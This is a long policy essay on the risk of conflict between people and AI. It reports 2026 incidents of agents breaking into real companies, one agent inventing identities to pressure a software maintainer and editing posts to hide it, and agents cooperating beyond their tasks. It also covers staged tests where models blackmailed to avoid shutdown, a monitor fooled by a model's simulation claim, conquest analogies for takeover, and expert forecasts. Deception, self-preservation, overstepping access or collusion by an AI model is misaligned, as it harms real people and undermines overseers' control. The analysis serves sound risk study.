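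In August Anthropic also found a fourth break-in, made in January by an early version of Opus 4.6, in a set of records that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. In the four cases it saw no coordination between agents, no attempt to escape oversight and no goal beyond the task. Anthropic is not the ideal judge of its own models, and it has signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently. But its revised account is harsher on the models than the first, which counts in the company's favour.

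### An agent that worked on a person

The case with the most obvious human opponent comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving them internet access and switching off the developers' filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents went beyond the test in 10 runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

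In the most serious sequence of events, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, who refused. When somebody challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. AISI's security monitoring then caught the agent's unusual network traffic. Staff contained the incident within about an hour and have found no resulting harm, though they say harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

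AISI attributes the agent's deception to overreach, describing it as a by-product of trying to solve the challenge. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior", after the spirit who grants a wish in a way the wisher would never have chosen. AISI's setup made the deception more likely. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to think there was no legitimate solution, and nobody had told it to leave real people alone. But agents also used deception in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

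Of all the incidents, this one comes closest to hostility. When a maintainer stood in its way, the agent looked for a way around them. It seems to have been trying to get the code approved, and there is no sign that harming the maintainer was a goal. But an adversary can act the same way for the same reason, and a more capable one might have succeeded. AISI can't yet say when, or whether, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

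### Incidents outside hacking tests

All of these agents had instructions to hack something, and most had no safety filters, which limits what we can infer about ordinary use. OpenAI found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when it gave them the instructions and software that its customers' agents use.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes the company's limited internal use of a model built to work for long stretches. OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its tests had missed, and suspended access. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, lists four kinds of conduct, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around limits on data access. Some of the websites belonged to American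 government agencies. Anthropic says the effects were minimal and these cases were much less severe than the break-ins.

The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian report that draws on Bloomberg, describes two incidents. Claude Haiku 4.5 claimed on a police website that it remembered seeing a man who matched the description in a murder case, and left the name and contact fields blank. Anthropic's agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department. An anonymous false tip wastes detectives' time but gains the agent nothing, so this looks more like careless form-filling than a plan.

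A third company, Meta, disclosed in August that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system after a testing firm made a mistake in the set-up, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), on Rep. Lieu's website. In each case, a capable agent had a hard task and more access than anyone had realised. It's less clear how often such an agent will misbehave. Anthropic found four serious cases in hundreds of millions of records, but the model had no chance to do harm in a great many of those records. AISI found 10 bad runs in 122, in a test that gave the model ample opportunity to misbehave.

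### Blackmail in staged tests

The main evidence that AI systems might protect themselves comes from 2025 experiments in which Anthropic placed models in fictional office scenarios. In the best-known one, as Claw Times recounts, Claude Sonnet 3.6 discovered that an executive was having an affair and threatened to expose it to avoid being shut down. Earlier Claude models blackmailed, sabotaged or otherwise tried to preserve themselves in up to 96 percent of the test scenarios. Blackmail is coercion, so in a real company this would have started a conflict with AI.

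Sceptics have good reasons to discount the result. The experimenters wrote both the affair and the threat of shutdown into the story, which made blackmail an obvious option. Nobody knows how often real work would present the same choice, and the figure of "up to 96 percent" is the worst result. A model may also recognise that the scenario is fictional and play the part. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic believes the behaviour came originally from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. That explanation lends some support to the idea that the models were repeating a familiar story.

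One reply is that a habit can be harmful wherever it came from. A model that has learned from fiction to threaten people who try to switch it off would still threaten them. Staged tests are a poor guide to how often a model will do something, but a single clear case refutes the claim that it never would.

In 2026, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real companies. This is a better reply to sceptics who take comfort in the idea that models misbehave only when they think they are being tested. If a model can convince itself that it is in a test whenever that is convenient, then its belief doesn't protect anyone.

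Staged tests can also be too reassuring. Claw Times reports that every Claude model released since Haiku 4.5, in October 2025, has scored perfectly on the blackmail tests. Anthropic credits training that teaches models why such conduct is wrong, which worked better than showing them examples of good behaviour. Yet Opus 4.7, released after Haiku 4.5, broke into a real company in four runs. Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misconduct as serious as Mythos 5's, because it had never tried a hacking exercise with no solution within the rules and mixed signals about whether the target was real. The tests seem good at confirming that developers have fixed known faults.

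### Which reading fits

The table gives the reading that each case best supports, with the facts that fit it least.

| Case | Best-supported reading | What fits it least |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Overreach | Agents helped one another at a cost to their own tasks |
| Mythos 5 in Anthropic's test | Overreach, after a faulty set-up | The model kept writing that nothing was real |
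| AISI's challenge | Overreach | It also happened when the task was solvable |
| Forms on government websites | Overreach through carelessness | A false police tip served no obvious task |
| Blackmail in staged tests (2025) | Self-protection or artefact | Newer Claude models no longer do it |

The help that OpenAI's agents gave one another is the hardest fact to explain as overreach. Nobody had asked them to help, and some wrote that it would do nothing for their own task. OpenAI thinks the habit spread from training in which agents work together on purpose. Whatever its origin, nobody assigned this goal, and it let separate agents act as a group. Goldstein imagines AI systems fighting people in this way, without a government of their own.

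Experiments that change one thing at a time would help distinguish these explanations. If agents are overreaching, they should mostly stop when the task has a legitimate solution. If they are protecting themselves, they should misbehave more on the same task when they learn that someone plans to retrain them or switch them off. If the behaviour is an artefact, it should disappear once the agent has unmistakable evidence that its targets are real. A hostile agent should do harm even when a harmless route would work equally well. Anthropic has run versions of the realism experiment, but the METR and Redwood investigators had no mandate to investigate whether OpenAI's agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

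Reading the agents' reasoning is quicker but less reliable. Fortune cites research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real motives, and Anthropic's July account shows what can happen when people take that reasoning at face value. One of Anthropic's new monitoring tools made the same mistake. When it was later run on the Mythos 5 record, it missed the attack because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

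Overreach is the least sinister explanation that involves a real fault in the AI, but it can still lead to conflict. The argument that an AI might fight people doesn't depend on malice, only on the AI having a goal, facing an obstacle and judging that force or deceit would help. Several of these agents met all three conditions, but their goals weren't large or lasting enough to keep them fighting once people had cut them off.

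### How close this came to a loss of control

Two risk assessments came out before any of these disclosures. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that AI was not yet capable enough for a loss of control. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic judged the risk that their models' misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible".

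The July incidents are a reason to raise our estimate of what agents can do. Hundreds of agents divided up work, kept a project going for days while individual agents came and went, and broke into the live systems of a technology company. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a collective of agents attacking without authorisation. None of this amounted to a loss of control, because regaining control was fairly easy. Hugging Face revoked the agents' access, and AISI shut down its machines.

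People can do that only once they have noticed, and they have a poor record of noticing. AISI's alarm went off within days, but neither of the two companies that Anthropic first reached knew that a model had been in its systems. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke in in January 2026, and Anthropic found the break-in in August.

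## Decide how much concern an uncertain risk deserves

The break-ins of 2026 are evidence of what AI agents can do, but an official also needs to know how likely something much worse is. People and AI systems have never fought a sustained conflict, so there are no past cases to count, and every published estimate is a judgment. Researchers have gathered thousands of these judgments, but nearly all are about extinction or some other disaster, and very few are about conflict itself.

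### What experts say the chances are

Some of the newest figures come from a panel that answers questions about AI every month. It includes members of the public, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) and experts, whom *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes as computer scientists, economists and technologists. The round covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute asked how likely it was that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. Panel members answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. These are the median expert's answers:

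| Progress in AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Ten percent of the world's population is more than 800 million people, so a conflict with AI could be terrible and still fall below that threshold. The institute also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert put the chance of that at 62 percent, the median superforecaster at 70 percent, and the public at 35 percent. The causes that forecasters mentioned most were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Neither has to involve a conflict with AI, so even these high estimates are weak evidence about the risk of conflict.

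*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the subject because misaligned AI is one of the 24 risks it covers. The researchers surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, and participants could read one another's reasons and change their answers between rounds. On average, the experts put the chance that misaligned AI would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at about 17 percent if governments and companies carried on as before, and 9 percent if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk. But such a catastrophe needn't involve a conflict with AI either.

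Journalists and politicians most often quote an older figure from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. One version of a question asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered that version, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

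Well-known individuals differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of "doom" from below 0.01 percent, for Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Dario Amodei's is 10 to 25 percent. In September 2026 the Hungarian news site Origo reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at Anthropic, saw a more than 10 percent chance that AI destroys humanity within ten years.

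### Why the numbers differ so much

Much of the spread comes from people having different outcomes in mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 1 percent even if progress is rapid, while Saeri and colleagues' panel put the chance of one from misaligned AI alone at 9 to 17 percent over about the same years. But Saeri and colleagues set a much lower bar for a catastrophe, which could be a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to things like democracy.

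Those thresholds are far from equal. American regulators value a life saved at somewhat more than $10 million, so a million deaths would be a loss of over $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Online crime alone could come close to the financial threshold. The FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, and the institute's experts see a one-in-four chance that losses will reach at least $93 billion in 2031 if AI progresses rapidly. One expert who answered 10 percent may have been thinking of a very bad year for fraud, and another of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have had different harms in mind.

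The choice of respondents also matters. The organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience an adapted version of the 2023 question, and the average answer before the event was about 50 percent, roughly three times the researchers' mean. The audience was not typical, since it had chosen to attend an event about the end of the world, and the organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question.

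Critics suspected a similar bias in the 2023 survey, because only 15 percent of the researchers invited took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that hardly anyone dropped out on reaching the questions about extinction. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent. This is good evidence that worried researchers didn't inflate the result, but it is also a reason not to rely on the result too heavily, since a guess from someone who has barely considered a question is weak evidence about the answer.

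The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how AI Impacts framed its question about extinction. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when another research team let AI researchers describe their worries in their own words and sorted thousands of replies by hand, extinction was not what worried them. Both findings can be right, because people may give a risk some probability when asked about it directly but name other problems when asked what worries them.

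*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing, selection and anchoring (the pull of a number people have already seen) among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute has also had trouble with framing. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, it revised its first report on the panel after readers found that the report misdescribed the answers to one question.

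But better wording wouldn't remove the disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people who disagreed about the danger and worked together to find out why. The worried group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent.

We can now check the part of these forecasts about how fast AI improves. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 24 October 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and only the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Forecasters did better on some narrow questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was nearly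 exact on a set of very hard mathematics problems and fairly close on several other tests. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where forecasters were 20 percentage points too low, which is worrying given what AI agents did in July.

People can underestimate AI's abilities without underestimating its danger. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement were right, but points out that the upheaval they also predicted has been slow to arrive. Still, the institute's experts thought a catastrophe by 2050 five times more likely if progress was rapid than if it was slow. Anyone whose low estimate relied on slow progress should raise it.

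### Whether such numbers should guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments should not act on any of these figures. An insurer can justify the price of a car policy from past accidents, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid strike from thousands of small impacts and the laws of physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and governments will behave. The forecasts therefore rest on the forecaster's own judgment, and Kapoor and Narayanan call them "feelings dressed up as numbers".

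A forecaster's good record on elections and wars can't show whether they habitually exaggerate the probability of rare disasters. Kapoor and Narayanan illustrate this with a thought experiment about two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything. One reports it exactly, and the other does the same but never goes below 1 percent, even for one-in-a-million events. Under a standard scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which of them was better.

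Kapoor and Narayanan also think forecasters have reasons to exaggerate. People often go into AI research because they believe it will change the world, and people who worry about extinction are drawn to forecasting it. Their political objection is that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts what they may do, and a number that nobody can explain doesn't provide one.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people who refuse to give a number still rely on one. Calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, but a vaguer one that is harder to hold you to later. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, points to its question about whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The site's forecast was 34 percent on 15 December 2021, 45 percent on 28 January and 70 percent on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed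 "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. But a forecast about AI in 2100 lacks the advantages these forecasters had: many earlier invasions to learn from, troops at the border to watch, and an answer within weeks.

Aryeh Englander made a stronger reply in the discussion of the essay on AI Snake Oil. Kapoor and Narayanan say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. Englander asks how they can be sure of this if nobody can forecast that risk. Kapoor and Narayanan answer in a note to the essay that the burden of proof lies with those who want to limit other people's freedom. That rule is fair for a law that bans something, but it is less persuasive for a company deciding how closely to watch its own agents, because doing so takes away nobody's freedom.

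Kapoor and Narayanan advise governments to choose policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Governments can follow this advice without agreeing on a probability, but they need some idea of the range.

### How to act on a probability that people dispute

An official who has to decide on a precaution doesn't need to know the exact chance of a conflict. It is enough to know whether the chance is above or below the level at which the precaution pays for itself. Analysts call this the break-even point:

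Break-even chance per year = yearly cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × size of the loss)

Suppose that a conflict with AI would cost $10 trillion, and that a precaution costing $2 billion a year would cut the chance of it by one tenth. One tenth of $10 trillion is $1 trillion, and $2 billion is 0.2 percent of that, so the precaution is worth its cost if the chance of a conflict is more than 0.2 percent a year. People who put the chance at 1 percent a year and people who put it at 10 percent should both support the precaution, even though they disagree about the risk.

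Suppose that a second precaution would also halve the chance but cost $300 billion a year, because it holds back useful AI across the economy. Half of $10 trillion is $5 trillion, so this precaution is worth its cost only if the chance is above 6 percent a year.

| Believed chance per year | Expected yearly benefit of the $2 billion precaution | Expected yearly benefit of the $300 billion precaution |
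|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| 1% | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| 10% | $100 billion | $500 billion |

Someone who puts the probability at 10 percent expects a net gain of $200 billion a year from the expensive precaution, while someone who puts it at 1 percent expects a net loss of $250 billion. Here the probability matters a great deal, and redoing the calculation won't settle their disagreement.

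They might agree to pay for better evidence, though. An official who thinks they are equally likely to be right would estimate the risk at 5.5 percent, just below the break-even point, and so would turn the expensive precaution down. If a study could show for certain which of them was right, there would be an even chance of finding that the precaution was worth $200 billion a year, so the study would be worth up to $100 billion a year to this official. No real study would be so conclusive, but a much weaker one could still be worth far more than it cost. The worried and sceptical forecasters looked together for questions that events will settle by 2030 and whose answers would change somebody's mind. Providing this kind of evidence is the best use for such questions.

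The formula needs a yearly chance, but most surveys ask about a period of years. If the risk is spread evenly, 5 percent by 2050 comes to about 0.2 percent a year. The size of the loss matters as much as the probability. For a loss of $100 billion, Saeri and colleagues' lower limit for a catastrophe, the $2 billion precaution would be worth its cost only if the yearly chance were above 20 percent.

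A low forecast of AI risk may already assume that companies and governments will take precautions, so it doesn't show that those precautions are unnecessary. A reader of Kapoor and Narayanan's essay compared this to an asteroid. If we are certain that we would deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, the chance of a strike is almost zero, but that is no reason to cancel the plan to deflect it. Saeri and colleagues reduced this problem by asking for one forecast with extra efforts and one without.

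The least reliable number is often the share of the risk that the precaution removes, and some of the fiercest policy arguments are about it. If the $2 billion precaution cut the chance by a thousandth instead of a tenth, the break-even point would rise from 0.2 percent to 20 percent. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that restricting AI development would increase the danger, no probability could justify a restriction on these grounds.

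A precaution can be worth taking for its side benefits alone, even if people disagree about AI. Making computer systems harder to break into, for example, would also hinder ordinary criminals. If it prevented a tenth of the $21 billion in annual losses reported to the FBI, it would save $2.1 billion a year, which could cover its cost even if AI agents never fought anybody.

Experts also seem to agree more readily on mild measures. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American experts about 11 kinds of measure. The experts rated voluntary safety standards and rewards for finding and disclosing risks as the most promising, and mandatory audits and government restrictions as among the least. They weren't enthusiastic about any of the measures. They answered in January and February 2025, well before the break-ins,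 and several might answer differently now.

### Arguments from the worst case

Some people think the worst outcome is so bad that we needn't do such calculations. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) make a moderate version of this claim in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They write that "even a five percent probability" of the worst loss of control should compel decision-makers to treat it as a security priority, but they don't say where the 5 percent comes from or what period it covers.

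A 5 percent chance over the next five years is about 1 percent a year, but over the next century it is about 0.05 percent a year. Suppose the worst case would cost $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world produces in a year. The $300 billion precaution would then break even at 0.6 percent a year, so the 5 percent chance would justify it over five years but not over a century. The $2 billion precaution would be justified in both cases. The claim is a sound argument for taking the risk seriously, because a security priority can begin with cheap steps, but it doesn't justify any particular expensive one.

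Fear based on the 5 percent figure should lead a person to look into the danger, but not to act as though it had already arrived. A patient told that a lump has a 5 percent chance of being cancer has good reason to get it tested this week, but not to start chemotherapy.

A more general form of the argument is the precautionary principle, which in its strong version requires us to prevent a possible catastrophe even if the evidence is incomplete and the cost is high. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precautions carry risks of their own, so the principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Slowing AI down could delay new medicines or let a less careful developer take the lead, while not slowing it down could lead to conflict. He says the principle seems to give an answer only because people focus on one danger and forget the others.

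Sunstein also describes what he calls probability neglect. When an outcome stirs strong feelings, people respond to how bad it would be and hardly notice how likely it is, so they may pay almost as much to remove a tiny chance of it as a large one. A fear that stays equally strong whether the chance is 10 percent or 0.1 percent is therefore suspect. Calm can be misplaced too, because a danger that nobody can picture clearly may attract less fear than it deserves.

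Sunstein still accepts a narrower form of precaution. When a catastrophe is possible and nobody can put a reliable probability on it, he would guard against the worst outcome, so long as we count what the precautions cost and what new risks they create. A conflict with AI could reasonably fall under that principle, though an official applying it would still prefer less expensive protections.

The most extreme version of the argument relies on a tiny chance of a vast loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, and Nick Bostrom later retold it as a story. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet, and promises to return the next day with far more money. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises the offer until the sum, multiplied by the tiny chance that he will pay it, is worth more than the wallet.

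Arguments about AI can go wrong in the same way. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that if we count everyone who might ever be born as part of the loss, preventing extinction will always come first, however unlikely it is. The break-even formula doesn't prevent this. If we multiply the $10 trillion loss by a million, the $2 billion precaution breaks even at a yearly chance of one in 500 million, and the $300 billion one at about one in 17 million. Almost any measure would then pass, including contradictory ones such as banning advanced AI and racing to build it before a rival does, so the calculation would no longer help anyone choose between them.

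But most concern about AI doesn't depend on probabilities that small. Even the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 percent. That is roughly an American's lifetime chance of drowning, a risk people think is high enough to justify fences around swimming pools. A lesser conflict must be at least as likely as the worst one. An official can therefore ignore the astronomical numbers, count only losses a finance ministry would recognise, and still find precautions worth paying for.

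The size of an imagined loss should not by itself determine how much we fear it, because any stranger could then terrify us by naming a bigger number. The mugger's threat deserves hardly any fear, because the only reason to believe it is that he made it. The danger from AI deserves more, because AI agents have already broken into companies and lied to the people in their way. How much more depends on evidence that is still coming in.

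## Choose which human threat to compare AI with

While the evidence is thin, people rely on comparisons. Elon Musk has called AI "vastly more risk than North Korea". *Irrational AI-nxiety*, a 2017 Quillette essay by a psychologist, quotes this remark, disagrees with it, and compares AI with the domestic dog instead. Others have compared AI with a disloyal employee, a slave revolt and the Spanish conquest of Mexico. The choice matters because each comparison suggests a response, and a response that suits one threat may not work against another. Governments sign treaties with rival states, for example, while a company that suspects embezzlement checks its accounts.

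### How to test a comparison

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the usual form of an argument from analogy. A case we know resembles one we don't in certain ways and has some further feature, so the other case plausibly has that feature too. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid used this reasoning to suggest that other planets might have inhabitants, because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. These similarities are real but weak evidence of life, because a planet can have all of them without air or water.

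A human threat is a good comparison for AI when the features they share are the ones that produce the outcome. In 1932 the House of Lords held the maker of a bottle of ginger beer liable to a customer who fell ill because there was a dead snail in it. The maker could have foreseen the harm, and the customer had no chance to examine the drink. Courts later applied the same principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse. They did not apply it to a workman injured by a faulty crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. A lift looks much more like a crane than like a bottle of ginger beer, but the deciding factor was the chance to inspect. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy by the relations that hold in both cases, whether or not the things look alike.

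For AI, the test has three steps:

1. Name the outcome in the known case, such as a war or a theft.
2. List the features that produced it. A feature belongs on the list if the outcome would probably have been different without it.
3. Check whether AI has each feature, and mark the ones that nobody can check yet.

Unknown features should stay on the list as unknowns, because people will be tempted to count them as similarities if they are frightened or as differences if they are relaxed.

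Even a good comparison is only a modest argument. In *By Parallel Reasoning*, a review of a book on analogy, Easwaran notes that arguments from analogy are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones, and that people use them where they don't yet understand enough to do better. A comparison can also mislead people for years. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought that atoms gave off light much as tuning forks give off sound, so they searched the light for the patterns a tuning fork would produce. Quantum mechanics later showed that the explanation was entirely different.

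### How AI differs from any human opponent

Some features of AI have no parallel in any human enemy, so they matter in every comparison. People build AI systems and train their goals, though not precisely, and can test a system thousands of times. Anthropic could replay one of its models' break-ins with different evidence, which investigators can't do with a human spy's decisions. This is a great advantage, though a smaller one if a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested.

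Researchers can also partly inspect a model's inner workings. In his November 2025 essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith says that researchers often find concepts that people recognise, but warns that they may be more likely to notice and report those. He also points out that evolution could not have made our ancestors want to spread their genes as such, because nobody had the concept of a gene until recently. An AI, by contrast, learns concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, from human writing, so developers can try to train it to value them. Carlsmith thinks that understanding honesty makes an AI more likely to be motivated by it, though it doesn't guarantee this.

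Carlsmith adds that the AI systems that had misbehaved by then were mostly pursuing goals people could understand, such as finishing a task. The break-ins of 2026 fit that description, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. He also objects to counting every bad incident as evidence that AI is hard to make safe while ignoring the far more common cases in which it behaves well.

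The ease of copying AI adds to the fear of it. An intelligence service needs years to train one good agent, but anyone with enough computers can run a thousand copies of a capable AI, and losing one does little harm to the rest. All the copies share the same flaws, but this also lets developers who find a fault in one copy correct it in all of them.

Two other differences are only partly reassuring. AI did not evolve among rivals, so it may lack our desire for revenge and status, but it may also lack our pity. AI also depends for now on power stations, chip factories and the people who run them, so an AI that wiped out humanity today would soon stop working. That is a good reason to think extermination is unlikely in the near future, but a much weaker reason to rule out coercion, since people take hostages even though they then depend on the police for food.

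### A rival state

States fight when they want incompatible things, have their own forces, and can't rely on a court to enforce promises. They often hold back because each could destroy the other's cities and people. AI systems could also have aims incompatible with ours, and no court could easily bind a system that had escaped its operators. But the threat of destruction applies poorly to AI, because an AI has no cities, and some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs. Threatening to retire a whole model might have more effect, judging by the staged blackmail tests, but it might also provoke the AI to act.

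The comparison also assumes that there would be two sides. In his 2023 blog post *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, the economist Robin Hanson says that people worried about AI tend to imagine AIs as much alike and good at conspiring. He argues that clever people could gang up on everyone else but don't, because they have little in common apart from being clever. The agents' cooperation in the Hugging Face attack is some evidence against his view, but they all ran on models from one company, which had trained agents to work together. Systems from competing companies might not cooperate.

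A government guided by this comparison would build up its forces, threaten retaliation and seek a treaty. But at present there is no AI government to sign one, and the AI agents that cause trouble run on our own computers, often with login details that somebody gave them. The comparison would fit much better if AI systems controlled their own power supply and chip production.

### An oppressed group that rebels

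In 1791 enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose against the slaveholders, and by 1804 they had won independence as Haiti. They had suffered extreme cruelty, they greatly outnumbered the slaveholders, and the revolution in France had divided their rulers.

AI systems already work without having agreed to, and people can alter them or shut them down. They could also become very numerous. But nobody knows whether they feel anything, so nobody knows whether they could have a grievance. In Saklakov's model, an agent that expects an early shutdown has little to lose by fighting, so an AI might fight even without a grievance.

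In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson argues that if people enslave AIs that could plausibly resent it, a revolt could cause great death and destruction, so it would be better to leave such AIs free. He thinks owners would lose little money by doing so. Because AIs are easy to copy, their numbers would grow until their wages barely covered the cost of running them, leaving little profit for an owner. In his view, the main danger is that fear will make people refuse to free AIs.

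Hanson's arithmetic weakens this remedy. If a freed AI earned only enough to cover its upkeep, freedom would be worth little to it as well, unless all it wanted was to keep running or to be left alone. An AI that wanted resources for some large project would be free but poor, and it might still have a reason to seize them. Hanson calls this a "grabbier" revolution and says that any coalition with a temporary majority of force might attempt one. Working adults, for example, could kill the retired and take their savings. He thinks the main deterrents are legal punishment and the risk that whoever starts such a revolution may be the next victim. But the law can punish only those who are weaker than the police, and copies of a single model might not expect to turn on one another.

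Some companies have chosen the opposite plan. NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI* reports that in September 2026 Microsoft's AI researchers published guidelines under which AI models should not have rights or legal personhood. Freeing AI systems that have no grievances would needlessly give up control, but tightening control over systems that do have them could help cause the revolt it is meant to prevent. Neither plan is safe until we know whether AI systems have grievances, so research on that question is worth funding.

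### Conquerors from overseas

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro led fewer than 200 men into the Inca empire and captured its ruler. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo discusses these campaigns, along with Afonso de Albuquerque's seizure of ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, in his 2020 post *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. If these conquests are good precedents, an AI would not need to be vastly stronger than humanity to defeat it.

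The second step of the test is difficult because people disagree about what produced these victories. Kokotajlo puts most weight on better technology and strategy. Critics point to disease, since smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and epidemics killed enormous numbers of people across the Americas. Kokotajlo replies that disease did not help Afonso. But Afonso captured trading ports rather than empires, so his success needs less explaining. Both Spaniards also had local help. Thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala, an enemy of the Aztecs, fought beside Cortés, and Pizarro arrived just as an Inca civil war was ending. Kokotajlo admits to not being a historian, but says in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion.

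If disease was decisive, we can learn little about AI from the conquests, unless an AI used a biological weapon. If local quarrels were, the comparison is much more worrying, because countries and companies are competing over AI, and an AI could offer to help one of them against the others. AI agents have already tried to win people over, as one did with a programmer in AISI's hacking challenge.

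Cortés had an important advantage that AI lacks. His base was across an ocean, where the Aztecs could not reach his ships, his suppliers or his king. AI systems run in data centres at known addresses, on electricity that people can cut off, and researchers have studied them for years. A government that took the conquests as its model would try to keep people's advantages over AI, and would agree with its rivals in advance that none of them would accept an AI's help against the others.

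### Hurricanes and microbes

*Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, an essay that rejects the idea of AI as a rival mind, accepts the fears people have about any technology, such as that a bridge might collapse or trading software might lose billions. These fears don't depend on the technology having motives. This is the right approach to AI accidents, such as an agent wiping a hospital's records by mistake, and it leads to the same measures people take against hurricanes: forecasts, stronger buildings, drills and insurance.

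Raising a sea wall by a metre doesn't make the next hurricane's surge any higher, though. An AI agent that meets an obstacle will look for a way round it, so a defence that worked last year may fail this year even if the agent is no stronger.

Drug-resistant microbes are a closer comparison, because they adapt without wanting anything. An antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria, the resistant ones survive and multiply, and in time the drug stops working. Something similar can happen in training. If developers reward an agent for passing a check, they strengthen whatever behavior helps it pass, including undetected cheating, as happened at OpenAI.

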